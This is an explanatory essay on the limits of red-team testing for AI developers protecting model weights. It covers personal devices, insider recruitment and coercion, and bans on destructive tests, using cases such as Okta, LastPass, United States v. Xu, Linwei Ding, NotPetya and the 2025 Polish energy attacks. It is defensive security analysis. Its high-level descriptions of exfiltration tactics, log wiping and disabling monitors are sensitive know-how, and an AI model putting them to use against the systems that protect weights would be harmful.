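An employee at Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, signed in to Chrome on a work laptop with a personal Google account. The username and password for Okta's customer-support system were then saved to that account.

From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an intruder used them to open files belonging to 134 customers. Some files contained session tokens, which the intruder used to take over logged-in sessions at five customers.

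Bradbury (2023), Okta's chief security officer, wrote in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that the password most likely leaked when someone broke into the employee's Google account or a personal device. Okta had not confirmed this, and Bradbury did not attribute the intrusion to a state.

1Password, an Okta customer, reported suspicious activity on 29 September. Okta's investigators spent two weeks looking at the wrong log entries. They were checking for files opened through support cases, but the intruder had opened files through the general list, which produced a different type of entry. The investigators found the right entries only after another customer, BeyondTrust, gave them an IP address the intruder had used.

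A red team working under GitLab's rules could have used a support password it found on a volunteer's laptop, but couldn't have opened the employee's personal Google account to look for one.

### What volunteers can show

An opt-in programme solves much of the consent problem for company laptops, but volunteers probably differ from other employees. They may be more interested in security, and they know that a strange email could be from the red team.

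Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees volunteer. If 5% of the volunteers and 15% of everyone else would run a malicious file, a test of the volunteers would suggest that about 50 employees would run it. The true number would be 130. The bias could also go the other way if careful people refused for privacy reasons. The company can't tell which way the bias goes without data on people who didn't volunteer.

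A test that relies on volunteers may also miss the employees an attacker most wants to reach. At LastPass, four people held the key that the attacker wanted. If one employee in five volunteers at a company with four such key-holders, and they are as likely to volunteer as anyone else, there is about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that none of them is in the test.

One infected laptop may be enough for an attacker, so the exact share of staff who would fall for a trick matters little. An opt-in test is better at showing what happens after an infection than at measuring that share. If all laptops have the same security software and settings, a volunteer's machine is a fair test of whether anyone notices a keylogger and how far the volunteer's access extends. The company should still ask each of the few people with access to the weights to take part, and make it easy for them to refuse. It could also put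 their company laptops in scope without asking for volunteers, as long as it gives proper notice and local law allows it.

Testers also owe some care to the people they deceive. GitLab's *How the Red Team Operates* tells the team to offer these people a meeting afterwards, thank them and make clear that the exercise tested a process.

### Dummy devices and stolen sessions

A company can avoid most privacy problems by setting up a mock home computer for the test. It buys an ordinary PC, installs the kind of software people have at home, including an out-of-date media server, and connects it to a separate broadband line. It creates an account with the same access as a senior engineer's, and a willing employee logs in to it from that PC before the testers attack the machine.

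At LastPass, a test like this could have revealed that one password opened both vaults and that a stolen cookie bypassed the one-time code. It wouldn't have shown how many engineers had an old copy of Plex at home. An anonymous survey might give a rough estimate, although people don't always know what is on their computers.

The dummy has to reproduce employees' real habits, including those that company policy forbids. If the control team sets up the PC the way the security department would like, the testers will be attacking a much more secure computer than the one the engineer uses at home.

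Testers can also skip the device and start from a working session, as they might to imitate Storm-0558. The control team copies the session token from a test account, and the testers load it into a browser elsewhere. The test shows whether the system requires a new login, what the testers can reach and how quickly someone ends the session. This resembles what GitLab calls an "assumed breach", in which a trusted insider gives the team its initial access and the team leaves realistic traces for the defenders to find.

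After its break-in, Okta introduced a feature that makes administrators log in again if their session moves to a different network. Testers should try the token from a distant network first, and then through the dummy PC's own connection. An intruder who controls a home computer can send traffic through it, so the network won't appear to have changed.

### Making private devices useless for access

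When a company can't test an attack route, its best option is often to close it. For example, if an engineer's home computer can't access anything important, the company doesn't need to know what is installed on it.

A company can accept logins only from devices it manages. Each laptop has a secret key in a chip designed never to release it. When someone logs in, the server sends the laptop a random challenge, and the chip signs it with the key. An intruder with the right password on a different computer can't produce that signature. Physical security keys authenticate the person logging in in a similar way, and their response works only for the genuine website.

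In May 2023, LastPass banned staff from linking their vaults. It also introduced new authentication keys and, by the end of 2024, had given every employee a company phone. Okta blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops.

A red team can test these measures without touching anyone's property. The control team gives the testers a valid password and one-time code, and they try to log in to every company service from a computer the company doesn't manage; every attempt should fail. They should take particular care to test services outside the main network, such as password vaults, and the helpdesk, which might approve a new device for somebody who claims to be stranded without a laptop.

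If all the attempts fail, the company has good evidence that a stolen password isn't enough to log in. Malicious software on the managed laptop is still a risk, because an intruder there can wait for the engineer to log in and then use the open session, and the chip will sign whatever challenge the server sends. Login rules also don't protect against a phone that records a conversation.

### Protecting key staff at home

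RAND's recommendations for SL5, its highest security level, include personal protection for key staff. A state attacker can still follow an engineer home if the employer protects only its own buildings and laptops.

The Stack reported that after its break-in, LastPass was "hardening security" on the engineer's home network. An AI developer could offer the same help before an attack, for example by paying for a separate router for work, replacing old devices and giving engineers someone to call about a suspicious message on a private account.

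Staff may reasonably not want their employer's security team in their homes. The developer could instead pay an outside firm to do the work and report its detailed findings only to the employee. The employee could also hire that firm to test the home, if everyone who lives there agrees and the broadband company gives permission where it owns the router. The developer would learn only whether the work had been done, which is less than a red team would normally tell it, but more people might accept the offer on those terms.

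Such protection is expensive and intrusive, so a developer can offer it only to a limited number of people. If hundreds of employees can reach the weights, the developer should probably start by removing most of their access.

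## Bribery, threats and pressure on families

An engineer with access to model weights might also hand them over knowingly, for money or because someone has threatened a relative. Red teams may lie to employees but may not bribe or threaten them, so their tests can show a lot about whether employees can be tricked but very little about whether they would knowingly help an attacker.

### Where permitted deception stops

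The ECB allows bank testers to use email, telephone and in-person ruses if the bank consents and the plan complies with local law. Commercial contracts usually set about the same limits.

| Approach to an employee | Usual rule |
|---|---|
| An email that imitates the IT department and asks for a password | Allowed |
| A phone call from a "colleague" who is locked out of an account | Allowed, though some companies forbid it |
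| A false conference invitation, sent to a work address | Allowed |
| An email promising a bonus that doesn't exist | Often allowed, but likely to cause anger |
| Cash in return for a password | Forbidden |
| A threat to reveal an affair | Forbidden |
| A call to the employee's mother, claiming that her child has had an accident | Forbidden |

Even permitted deception can upset people. In December 2020 the web-hosting company GoDaddy sent its staff a phishing test that offered a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people fell for it and learned that they would get security training instead. GoDaddy apologised. The email was realistic, since criminals send similar ones, but it probably made some employees less willing to help the security team.

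### Why the employer's consent is not enough

A client can agree to a break-in on its own server because it bears the risk, but an employee threatened by a tester bears the harm without having agreed to it. An employee who does agree in advance won't be afraid, so the test won't show how he or she would respond to a real threat.

A threat may also be a crime even if the employer has signed a contract allowing it. In England, it is an offence to threaten to kill someone if the speaker intends the listener to fear that the threat is real. A tester who never meant to carry out the threat would still be guilty, because the exercise works only if the tester makes the employee believe it.

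Testers who approach an employee's relatives can be sued. In *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), a man told a woman as a practical joke that her husband had been badly injured. She became seriously ill from the shock, and an English court made him pay damages. A tester who phoned an engineer's mother with a similar story couldn't rely on the employer's permission, because the employer has no authority over her.

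Whether a tester can legally offer a staged bribe depends on the jurisdiction. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 covers offers as well as payments, so an employee's refusal wouldn't protect the tester. New York and California define commercial bribery as occurring without the employer's consent, so a staged bribe that the employer had approved might be legal there, although bribing a public official would not be.

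Even where staging a bribe is legal, it can harm the employee who accepts it. That person thinks the bribe is real and believes they have betrayed their employer, and their managers know they accepted it. They could lose their job over a temptation they might never otherwise have faced. Someone who gives in to a staged threat has felt real fear and may feel ashamed for years.

### How a Chinese officer approached a GE engineer

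In *United States v. Xu* (2024), the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. According to the ruling, Xu and his colleagues invited aviation experts from foreign companies to give talks in China between 2013 and 2018, generally choosing people with connections to the country. Xu used a false name, paid the guests' travel costs and gave them extra money after their talks. Local engineers met him before each visit to discuss the technology they wanted.

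In March 2017 David Zheng, an engineer at the jet-engine maker GE Aviation, received a LinkedIn message inviting him to speak at a university in Nanjing. Zheng specialised in composite fan blades, which GE's competitors had been unable to copy. He warned his hosts he couldn't share GE's secrets, but he didn't tell GE about the invitation, and before the trip he copied five export-controlled training files to his own computer without permission. After the talk his host gave him $3,500, which Zheng understood had come from Xu.

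The FBI interviewed Zheng that November, and he agreed to cooperate. Xu's requests then became bolder. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, Xu asked for design specifications in January 2018 and for a list of the files on Zheng's work computer in February. GE helped the FBI by supplying a two-page document marked as proprietary. Xu then asked Zheng to bring the computer to Europe. On 1 April Belgian police arrested Xu, who was carrying blank memory cards and $7,000 in envelopes.

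James Olson, a former CIA chief of counterintelligence, told the jury that all intelligence services recruit spies through the same step-by-step process. The early steps in Zheng's case were a talk, a fee and an invitation to return, which looked like ordinary academic life. A tester who offered an engineer cash at their first meeting would be imitating a much less skilled recruiter.

A red team could lawfully imitate the first step of such an approach by sending an engineer a fake speaking invitation at work and seeing whether the engineer reports it. The exercise would end before anyone discussed money or booked a flight. It would test a step that mattered at GE, where Zheng never reported his invitation.

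Xu used other methods. The Department of Justice says intelligence officers hacked or copied guests' computers in their hotel rooms while hosts took the guests to dinner. Xu also recruited insiders at a French engine maker's site in China, and in 2013 he directed one of them to plant malware on a visiting colleague's work computer.

A judge sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison, but he served only part of the sentence. The Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal* reported that President Biden granted him clemency to secure the release of Americans held in China.

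### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

Saudi Arabia recruited two people who already worked at Twitter. Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the site running. US prosecutors said a Saudi official gave Abouammo a luxury watch in late 2014 and later sent him at least $300,000. Abouammo looked up private details of accounts that criticised the royal family.

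Alzabarah met the same official in May 2015. According to the criminal complaint, he then looked up data on more than 6,000 Twitter accounts in about six months, although his job didn't require it. His managers confronted him that December, and he left for Saudi Arabia the next day. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes. Prosecutors didn't charge Alzabarah until 2019, years after he left, so the claims against him remain allegations.

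Twitter would not have needed to bribe anyone to find the weakness that Alzabarah used. If an engineer in the same job had volunteered to look up a few hundred test accounts, the company would have learned that he could open them and whether anyone would ask why.

### North Korean workers with false identities

A government can also get its own people hired. Thousands of North Korean programmers work remotely for foreign companies under false names, often with the help of someone in the United States who receives their work laptops and keeps them online. Christina Chapman ran such a "laptop farm" from her home in Arizona and helped North Koreans get work at more than 300 American companies. The scheme earned over $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

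KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, said in 2024 that it had hired a software engineer who used a stolen American identity and an altered photograph to pass four video interviews and a background check. Soon after the new employee's laptop arrived, the company's security team spotted malware on it and cut off its access. KnowBe4 said the worker hadn't obtained any of its data.

Most of these workers probably want wages, which help fund the North Korean government, but some have taken data. In 2025 the US Justice Department alleged that a participant in one scheme had accessed files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of the files were under American arms-export controls.

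A red team can test hiring by applying for a job under an invented name, with the knowledge of a senior person in human resources. It shouldn't use a real person's identity or forge a passport, so it may have to stop when the company asks for official documents. The control team can then treat the applicant as hired and give the testers a new employee's laptop. This would show what a fake employee could access in the first week, but not whether the company would have caught a good forgery.

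### Linwei Ding and what the court found

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions.

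Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. According to the original indictment, he copied the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection. The indictment also says that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at an American office while Ding was in China. Google found the uploads when it searched his network history after he resigned.

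While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began setting up another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

To convict him of economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controlled. They didn't have to show that the government had asked for anything. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case that the law doesn't require a foreign state to sponsor or coordinate the theft, Courthouse News reported.

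The prosecutors' main evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese state came from late 2023, when he applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. The prosecutors also said he intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. But he had made the uploads months before he applied. At a hearing in June, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer that Ding already meant to benefit a Chinese state body in the spring, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*.

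Later that month Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. Chhabria then ruled on the espionage counts in August. As quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that the trial had produced no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and had not shown that Ding intended to give officials the secrets. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted to make money from the Chinese government.

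A US court sentenced Ding, a former Google engineer, to one day less than a year in prison for stealing AI trade secrets, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*), and Ding is challenging his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies tied to Ding. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

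The case is good evidence that one employee could take a large amount of valuable AI material with the access he already had, but it isn't evidence that China recruited, paid or directed him. The charges concerned chips and software rather than model weights.

### Pressure on relatives at home

Some governments control people abroad by threatening family members they can reach. In 2017 Chinese officials brought the elderly father of a former Wuhan official from China to New Jersey to persuade his son to come home and face corruption charges. The following year two men left a note at the son's house saying that his wife and children would be all right if he returned and spent ten years in prison. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over the campaign.

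In 2020 Amnesty International published accounts from Uyghurs abroad who said that Chinese officers had threatened their relatives to silence them or make them inform on other Uyghurs. Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, said that his government arrested two of his brothers in 2018 to stop his criticism. The US State Department has reported that North Korean workers abroad face threats against their relatives if they try to escape.

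None of the technology cases above shows a government threatening relatives to obtain secrets. Belgian police found pictures of Zheng's family among Xu's photographs, but the Sixth Circuit doesn't describe a threat. An officer might collect family details to befriend someone. The threats against North Korean workers' relatives concern escape, and they don't establish why any particular worker stole data.

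These few prosecutions can't show whether a government has ever threatened an engineer's family to obtain AI technology. An engineer who gave in to protect a parent would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and so would the government that made the threat. Governments have used this kind of pressure for other purposes, so a developer can reasonably prepare for it, but shouldn't describe it as a proven method of stealing AI technology.

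Preparation mostly means giving employees a safe way to report such pressure. A red team can test part of this by having a volunteer tell the company's security team an invented story about a threatened relative. The test would show whether the security team knows whom to call and keeps the report confidential. It would also show whether the security team's first response is to suspend the employee, which would discourage employees facing real threats from reporting them.

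### An employee who plays the insider

Testers can also skip the recruitment and test what a recruit could do. An engineer with ordinary access to the weights agrees to play the insider. The control team provides a signed authorisation letter, a dummy file the size of the weights and an outside storage account that the company controls. The engineer then tries to get the file out while the blue team is unaware of the test.

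Ding's method is an obvious one for an insider to try, though it suits documents better than a weights file of several terabytes. RAND notes that most uses of the weights don't require people to read the whole file, so a developer can let engineers run a model through software designed to prevent copying. The insider can then try to get around that software.

The test should above all establish whether one person can copy the weights alone. After Edward Snowden leaked documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013, the agency introduced a two-person rule for some of its system administrators' work. A developer might require a second engineer to approve every copy of the weights. To test this rule, the insider could ask an unsuspecting colleague to approve a copy for a new data centre. If the colleague approves it without checking that the data centre exists, the rule offers little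 protection.

This deceives the colleague in roughly the way a false email would, and the company should treat a careless approval as a problem with the process. The volunteer is also an imperfect stand-in for a real recruit. Someone who knows that the police won't come may take risks that a real recruit would avoid, and colleagues won't see the unexplained money or strange travel that might give a real one away.

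### Integrity tests and the objections to them

RAND lists employee integrity testing among the measures for SL4, its second-highest security level. In policing, an integrity test is a staged temptation. An undercover investigator might hand an officer a "lost" wallet full of cash and check whether the officer records all of it. An AI developer could stage anything from a suspicious speaking invitation to an actor offering an employee $50,000 for a file.

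Critics say that a staged bribe creates wrongdoing that might never have happened otherwise. In 2015 Moldova's Constitutional Court struck down parts of a law that allowed investigators to run integrity tests on public officials. Defenders reply that people in sensitive jobs already accept background checks and monitoring, and that a real spy would do them far more harm than a test would. The company could tell applicants about the tests and promise not to punish anyone who fails.

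That promise would be hard to keep. A manager who has watched an engineer agree to sell a file can't responsibly leave that engineer with access to the weights, and removing the access will feel like a punishment.

Staged bribes might also damage trust between employees and the security team, which relies on employees to report real approaches. Supporters of these tests can answer that employees who know any strange offer might be a test have a reason to report every one. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how the company has treated people in earlier tests.

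Xu generally looked for people with connections to China. An employer that chose staff to test in the same way would be singling them out by ancestry or national origin, which could be illegal discrimination. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese espionage, partly because many people believed it treated researchers with ties to China unfairly. Choosing at random from everyone with access to the weights is fairer, though less realistic.

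It seems worth testing whether staff report a suspicious invitation or refuse an improper request, as long as they are given notice and not punished. The case for staging bribes is much weaker, because staged bribes do more harm and the company learns very little from them.

### How likely a given person is to yield

If an actor offers money to 20 engineers and all of them refuse, the result is still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about 14% of engineers being willing to accept. The test also shows only how they respond to that sum from that stranger on that day. An engineer who refuses $50,000 might behave differently after a year of friendship, during a divorce or when a parent is in danger.

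Real bribery attempts have both failed and succeeded. In 2020 a Russian man offered a Tesla employee in Nevada $1 million to install malware, and the employee reported him. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff to copy customers' data. Nobody can calculate from such cases how often people accept bribes, because the public rarely hears about offers that are quietly refused or secretly accepted.

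Screening employees doesn't solve the problem either. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. It estimated that a lie-detector test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Expert judgement on insider threats is also limited. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed for its study, two specialised in the subject.

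A company can still reduce the risk without knowing how likely any one person is to yield. Assume, for illustration, that each person with access has an independent 1% chance of agreeing to help a thief. If 200 people can each copy the weights alone, there is about an 87% chance that at least one would agree. If every copy requires two people, the chance that at least two of the 200 would agree is about 60%. Keeping that rule and cutting access to ten people lowers the chance to about 0.4%.

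The true risk could be much higher or lower than 1%, and a thief would still have to find the willing people. If one spy recruits several friends, their decisions won't be independent. But the developer can count the people with access, and a consenting insider can test whether one person acting alone could copy the weights without a second person's approval.

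## Outages and destruction of data

Most red-team contracts forbid testers from destroying data or interrupting a service. State attackers do both, sometimes because damage is their goal and sometimes because it helps them steal. An engineer who steals a file may also delete the logs that recorded the theft, which a volunteer playing the thief in a test usually can't do.

### What the ban covers

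Testers may not send a website so much traffic that it stops responding, which is one form of denial-of-service attack. They may not delete or encrypt the client's files or damage its equipment, and they record every change they make so they can reverse it. Many clients also forbid testing at certain times, such as the weeks before Christmas for a shop or the end of the financial year for a bank.

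Some clients exclude fragile systems altogether. Factories and power stations often run on old controllers whose designers assumed every message would come from a trusted machine, and an unexpected message can make a controller freeze. Testers usually start by scanning a network to see which addresses reply, but the security company Rapid7 rules out even this scan on fragile systems.

Past accidents during tests explain the caution. A gas utility once hired a security company to test its office network, and the testers strayed into a section connected to the pipeline control system. The control system locked up, and the utility couldn't send gas for four hours. At a chip factory, a scan meant only to count the machines on the network froze a production system and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. Both accidents happened at least twenty years ago, but a client more recently told Rapid7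 that its previous testers had taken down critical infrastructure for over eight hours. Rapid7 heard this second-hand and sells a competing service.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a review by the US Congress's auditors of military tests between 2012 and 2017, reports that scanning alone shut down parts of some weapon systems. One team had to stop its test for safety reasons.

The same review found that the military had never tested some systems, partly because officials feared that a test would interfere with operations. A client that excludes a controller because a scan might crash it already knows that an intruder on the same network could crash it too. The test report should list that as a weakness.

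### Attacks meant to cause damage

On 27 June 2017, the day before a Ukrainian public holiday, Russian military hackers used the update system of a Ukrainian tax program to install malware now known as NotPetya. It spread by itself between computers, using passwords it found on each machine and an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost control of. It scrambled the computers' disks and displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their data.

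The White House assessed the damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost nearly all of its roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that check logins across a Windows network. Maersk had relied on these servers to back each other up. One survived because a power cut had disconnected its office in Ghana. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days and estimated its losses at up to $300 million.

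A red team couldn't safely release even a harmless program that spreads by itself, because nobody could guarantee it would stay within the agreed scope. NotPetya's makers targeted Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world, including Russia's own state oil company.

The attack on Polish energy sites during snowstorms on 29 December 2025 did much less damage. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, the hackers broke into the systems of at least 30 wind and solar farms and disabled the controllers that let the grid operator supervise them. The farms continued to generate electricity.

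On the same day, the hackers tried to destroy data at a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They controlled the plant's Windows network and used it to distribute a wiper, a program that makes files or whole disks unusable. The plant's security software detected and blocked the wiper.

A second heating plant, which serves about 50,000 people, fared worse. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the hackers reached the plant from a wind farm through a private mobile network that the grid operator uses to communicate with remote equipment. They explored the plant's network for a week, including on Christmas Day, then stopped several controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, but the operators responded quickly and no customer lost heat or electricity.

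The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska linked the attack to Centre 16 of Russia's FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos had named a different group with moderate confidence. Britain and the EU sided with CERT Polska in July 2026. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* said the attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. CERT Polska's evidence supports a narrower claim, that the attack threatened the heating of about that many customers. Its analysis found that losing all 30 wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the grid.

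Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, appears to be preparing for sabotage. In February 2024 American and allied agencies said it had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and stayed in some of them for at least five years. At a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, the hackers remained for about 300 days and copied information about the grid's layout.

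The agencies concluded that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, partly because its choice of victims made little sense for ordinary spying. China denies involvement. The agencies described no outage that the group had caused, so their conclusion about its purpose is an inference, though a reasonable one.

### Damage that helps a thief

In February 2016, hackers whom the United States later linked to North Korea sent fraudulent payment orders from Bangladesh's central bank. Their malware deleted records of the transfers and interfered with a printer that produced a paper copy of each one. Staff assumed the printer had an ordinary fault, and the delay helped the hackers steal $81 million.

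Two years later hackers used a virus to wreck thousands of computers at Banco de Chile while they stole about $10 million. The bank's general manager said it first treated the virus as the main problem, then noticed strange international transfers. The security company FireEye attributed the theft to a North Korean group that it described as willing to destroy its victims' networks afterwards.

Thieves can also cause damage by accident, because exploits don't always work as intended. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that early versions of EternalBlue, the National Security Agency (NSA) exploit that NotPetya later used, crashed so many computers that some of the agency's hackers called it EternalBlueScreen. Edward Snowden told Wired that in 2012 the NSA disabled a central router in Syria while trying to install spying software on it, cutting most of the country off from the internet. Snowden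 had heard this from an intelligence officer, and the NSA has never confirmed it.

An attacker can also break one system so that people fall back on a weaker one. Hours after Britain declared war on Germany in August 1914, a British ship cut German telegraph cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to rely more on radio and other countries' cables, which Britain could intercept. This let British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, in which Germany proposed an alliance with Mexico. A modern thief might jam a mobile network so that phones switch to 2G, an older standard that is much easier to intercept.

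### How much of a test the ban removes

Under a ban on outages and data destruction, testers can still carry out almost all of a theft test, including breaking in and copying the dummy weights file to an outside server. They can't wipe logs, disable monitors or use unreliable exploits, but a thief who hopes to remain unnoticed will avoid most of that too, since a crash may lead someone to investigate.

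A sabotage test has to stop before the sabotage itself, which is the most important part. With the right permissions, a red team could have followed the hackers' route to the controllers at the second Polish heating plant, but it could not have stopped the turbine, so it would not have found out how the staff would react.

Maintenance was under way at that plant, and the company first assumed that the contractor's engineers had made a mistake. It reported the shutdown to CERT Polska only for information. American weapons testers once got a similar response when they rebooted a system to imitate a denial-of-service attack. GAO reports that the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.

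The US military has long limited red-team attacks in its exercises. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, wrote that in 2015 its red teams were often in a position to disrupt missions, but the officers in charge of exercises seldom let them attack as fully as an advanced enemy would. The military therefore had little data on how far the damage would spread or how long it would last. In another report, DOT&E explained that commanders didn't want to disrupt the exercise's other training goals, and said this created a false sense of confidence.

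Volt Typhoon is a partial exception. As far as is publicly known, the group has only entered networks, stayed hidden and collected information, all of which a red team can imitate. An ordinary test can therefore show a water utility whether it would catch the group now, but not how long customers would be without water if the group disrupted its systems.

### A thief who no longer needs to hide

Someone who steals model weights has less need for secrecy once the copy is complete, because the developer can't make a foreign government delete it. By contrast, a bank can sometimes recall a fraudulent transfer, and a company can replace a stolen password.

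Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. Copying them takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and less than half an hour at ten. A thief with the faster connection only has to stop the defenders from reacting for that half hour, and crashing their monitoring system might be enough. The thief could then wipe every machine involved to make it harder for the developer to work out what was taken.

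The hackers in the Polish case did much the same at the end of their attack. They had entered the second heating plant through a controller, which they damaged so badly that a laboratory recovered nothing from it. They also reset the wind farm's firewall, which erased its logs. CERT Polska needed more than three months to reconstruct the route.

The large heating plant shows how an intrusion can turn from theft to destruction. Months before the wiper attack, someone stole sensitive information and a database of the plant's login credentials. CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that the same hackers did both, though it thought the evidence pointed that way. Centre 16 does seem to carry out both theft and destruction. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) accuses it of years of spying, including on military email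 accounts.

A state still has good reasons to steal quietly. AI developers replace their best models within months, so continued access may be worth more than any single file. A noisy theft could expose an insider, use up a zero-day and lead to sanctions. But a state that expected a war, or thought that one model gave its rival a decisive advantage, might accept all these consequences.

The ban therefore has little effect on a test that simulates a patient thief, but a larger effect on one that simulates a thief in a hurry. A developer that has tested only against patient thieves may know that its monitors would detect a large transfer, but not whether anything would stop the transfer if the monitors failed.

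The control team can test this without actually crashing anything. At an agreed time, it switches off the main monitor without telling the blue team, and keeps a second monitor running to detect real intruders. The testers then start copying the dummy file. Ideally, the network would block large transfers whenever the main monitor is off. A fixed limit on the speed of outgoing data would also help, because at ten megabits per second the same two terabytes would take more than 18 days to copy.

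The control team can simulate wiped logs in a similar way. It leaves the logs intact but tells the investigators to treat certain machines as destroyed, then asks them to work out what data left the network. In Poland, investigators depended heavily on the mobile operator's records, which the hackers had not erased. A developer should find out before a theft whether it has comparable records somewhere an intruder can't reach.

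### What a replica leaves out

The most obvious way around the ban is to build a copy of the system and let the testers break it. They can run a wiper, cut the power or flood the network without affecting anyone outside the laboratory. A replica with the same hardware and software works as well as the original for many questions, such as whether a particular exploit crashes a particular controller, but it is likely to differ on others.

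| | Typical replica | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | Simulated or left out | Routes through another organisation's network |
| Settings | Recent and well documented | Default passwords and forgotten accounts |
| Size and load | Fewer machines and less traffic | How far a failure spreads and how long repairs take |
| Physical equipment | Simulated | Damage to a turbine when its controller stops |
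| Staff | Aware of the test | Whether they would mistake an attack for a fault |

Outside connections are probably the hardest part of a system to copy, because a replica's builders can include only the connections they know about. GAO found that several weapons tests limited or simulated links to other systems. At the second Polish heating plant, the hackers came in through the grid operator's mobile network. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack by that route, so engineers building a replica of the plant might well have left it out. The controller the hackers used to enter the plant still had its default password, which a careful engineer might have changed in a replica.

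CERT Polska now recommends that red teams test these private mobile networks. The heating plant would need the grid operator's permission to do so.

Replicas of large systems are also expensive, and someone has to check that they behave like the originals. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* describes a virtual copy of some of the older systems that the United States uses to command its nuclear forces. Those systems have too little spare capacity for testing alongside normal operations. As of its report for 2023, DOT&E had not yet validated the copy. A year later, it still listed the reliability of simulators and other stand-ins among the limitations it had found in military testing.

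An AI developer can build a replica of its systems more easily than a power company can, because it can reuse its configuration files to set up a second group of rented machines with closely matching software and settings. It probably can't afford to duplicate a full training cluster, though, and the replica won't include the cloud host's internal systems.

### Stopping just before the damage

Testers can also work on the live system and stop before the last step. For example, they might show that their account could delete the backups, then log out. This approach is cheap and fairly safe.

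However, the result can overstate or understate the damage a real attack would do. At the large Polish heating plant, a red team that gained control of the Windows network would have reported that it could destroy the company's data. When real hackers tried, security software blocked their data-wiping malware. At another company, the damage might be worse than the testers expect because machines that seem independent need the same login server.

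Testers can narrow this gap by creating a few hundred worthless files on one computer and running a program that destroys only those. If the security software stops the program, the client has some evidence that the software would stop a similar wiper. The result is weaker evidence about an attacker who switches the software off first.

Organisations can discuss steps too dangerous to test even in this form. The US Department of War (DoW, 2026) publishes a guide to exercises in which one team plans a realistic mission, another plans cyberattacks to prevent it, and a third group leads. DOT&E has designed wargames for the same purpose, so that commanders can face conditions that live exercises generally don't permit. These exercises are good at revealing that two departments each expect the other to make a decision, but they can't reveal a technical dependency that nobody in the room knows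 about.

### Planned failures and recovery drills

Some technology companies deliberately break their own live systems. Netflix has described a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. The company can then be fairly confident that losing one server won't interrupt its service. The engineers who run the system carry out the exercise and can limit it to failures they know how to reverse. A European bank would have to keep such an exercise separate from its red-team test, in which testers may not deliberately interrupt critical functions.

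Random failures don't imitate an attacker well, though. Maersk's network could have survived losing any one domain controller, or probably a dozen, but NotPetya reached nearly all of them in one day. Planned failures are more useful against sabotage if a red team chooses them by working out which few systems an attacker would destroy together. The company can then switch off those systems together, on a replica if the live service wouldn't survive it.

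Recovery drills assume the damage has already happened. Staff have to rebuild the service from backups on empty machines while someone times them. A drill at Maersk might have revealed that the company had no separate backup of its domain controllers.

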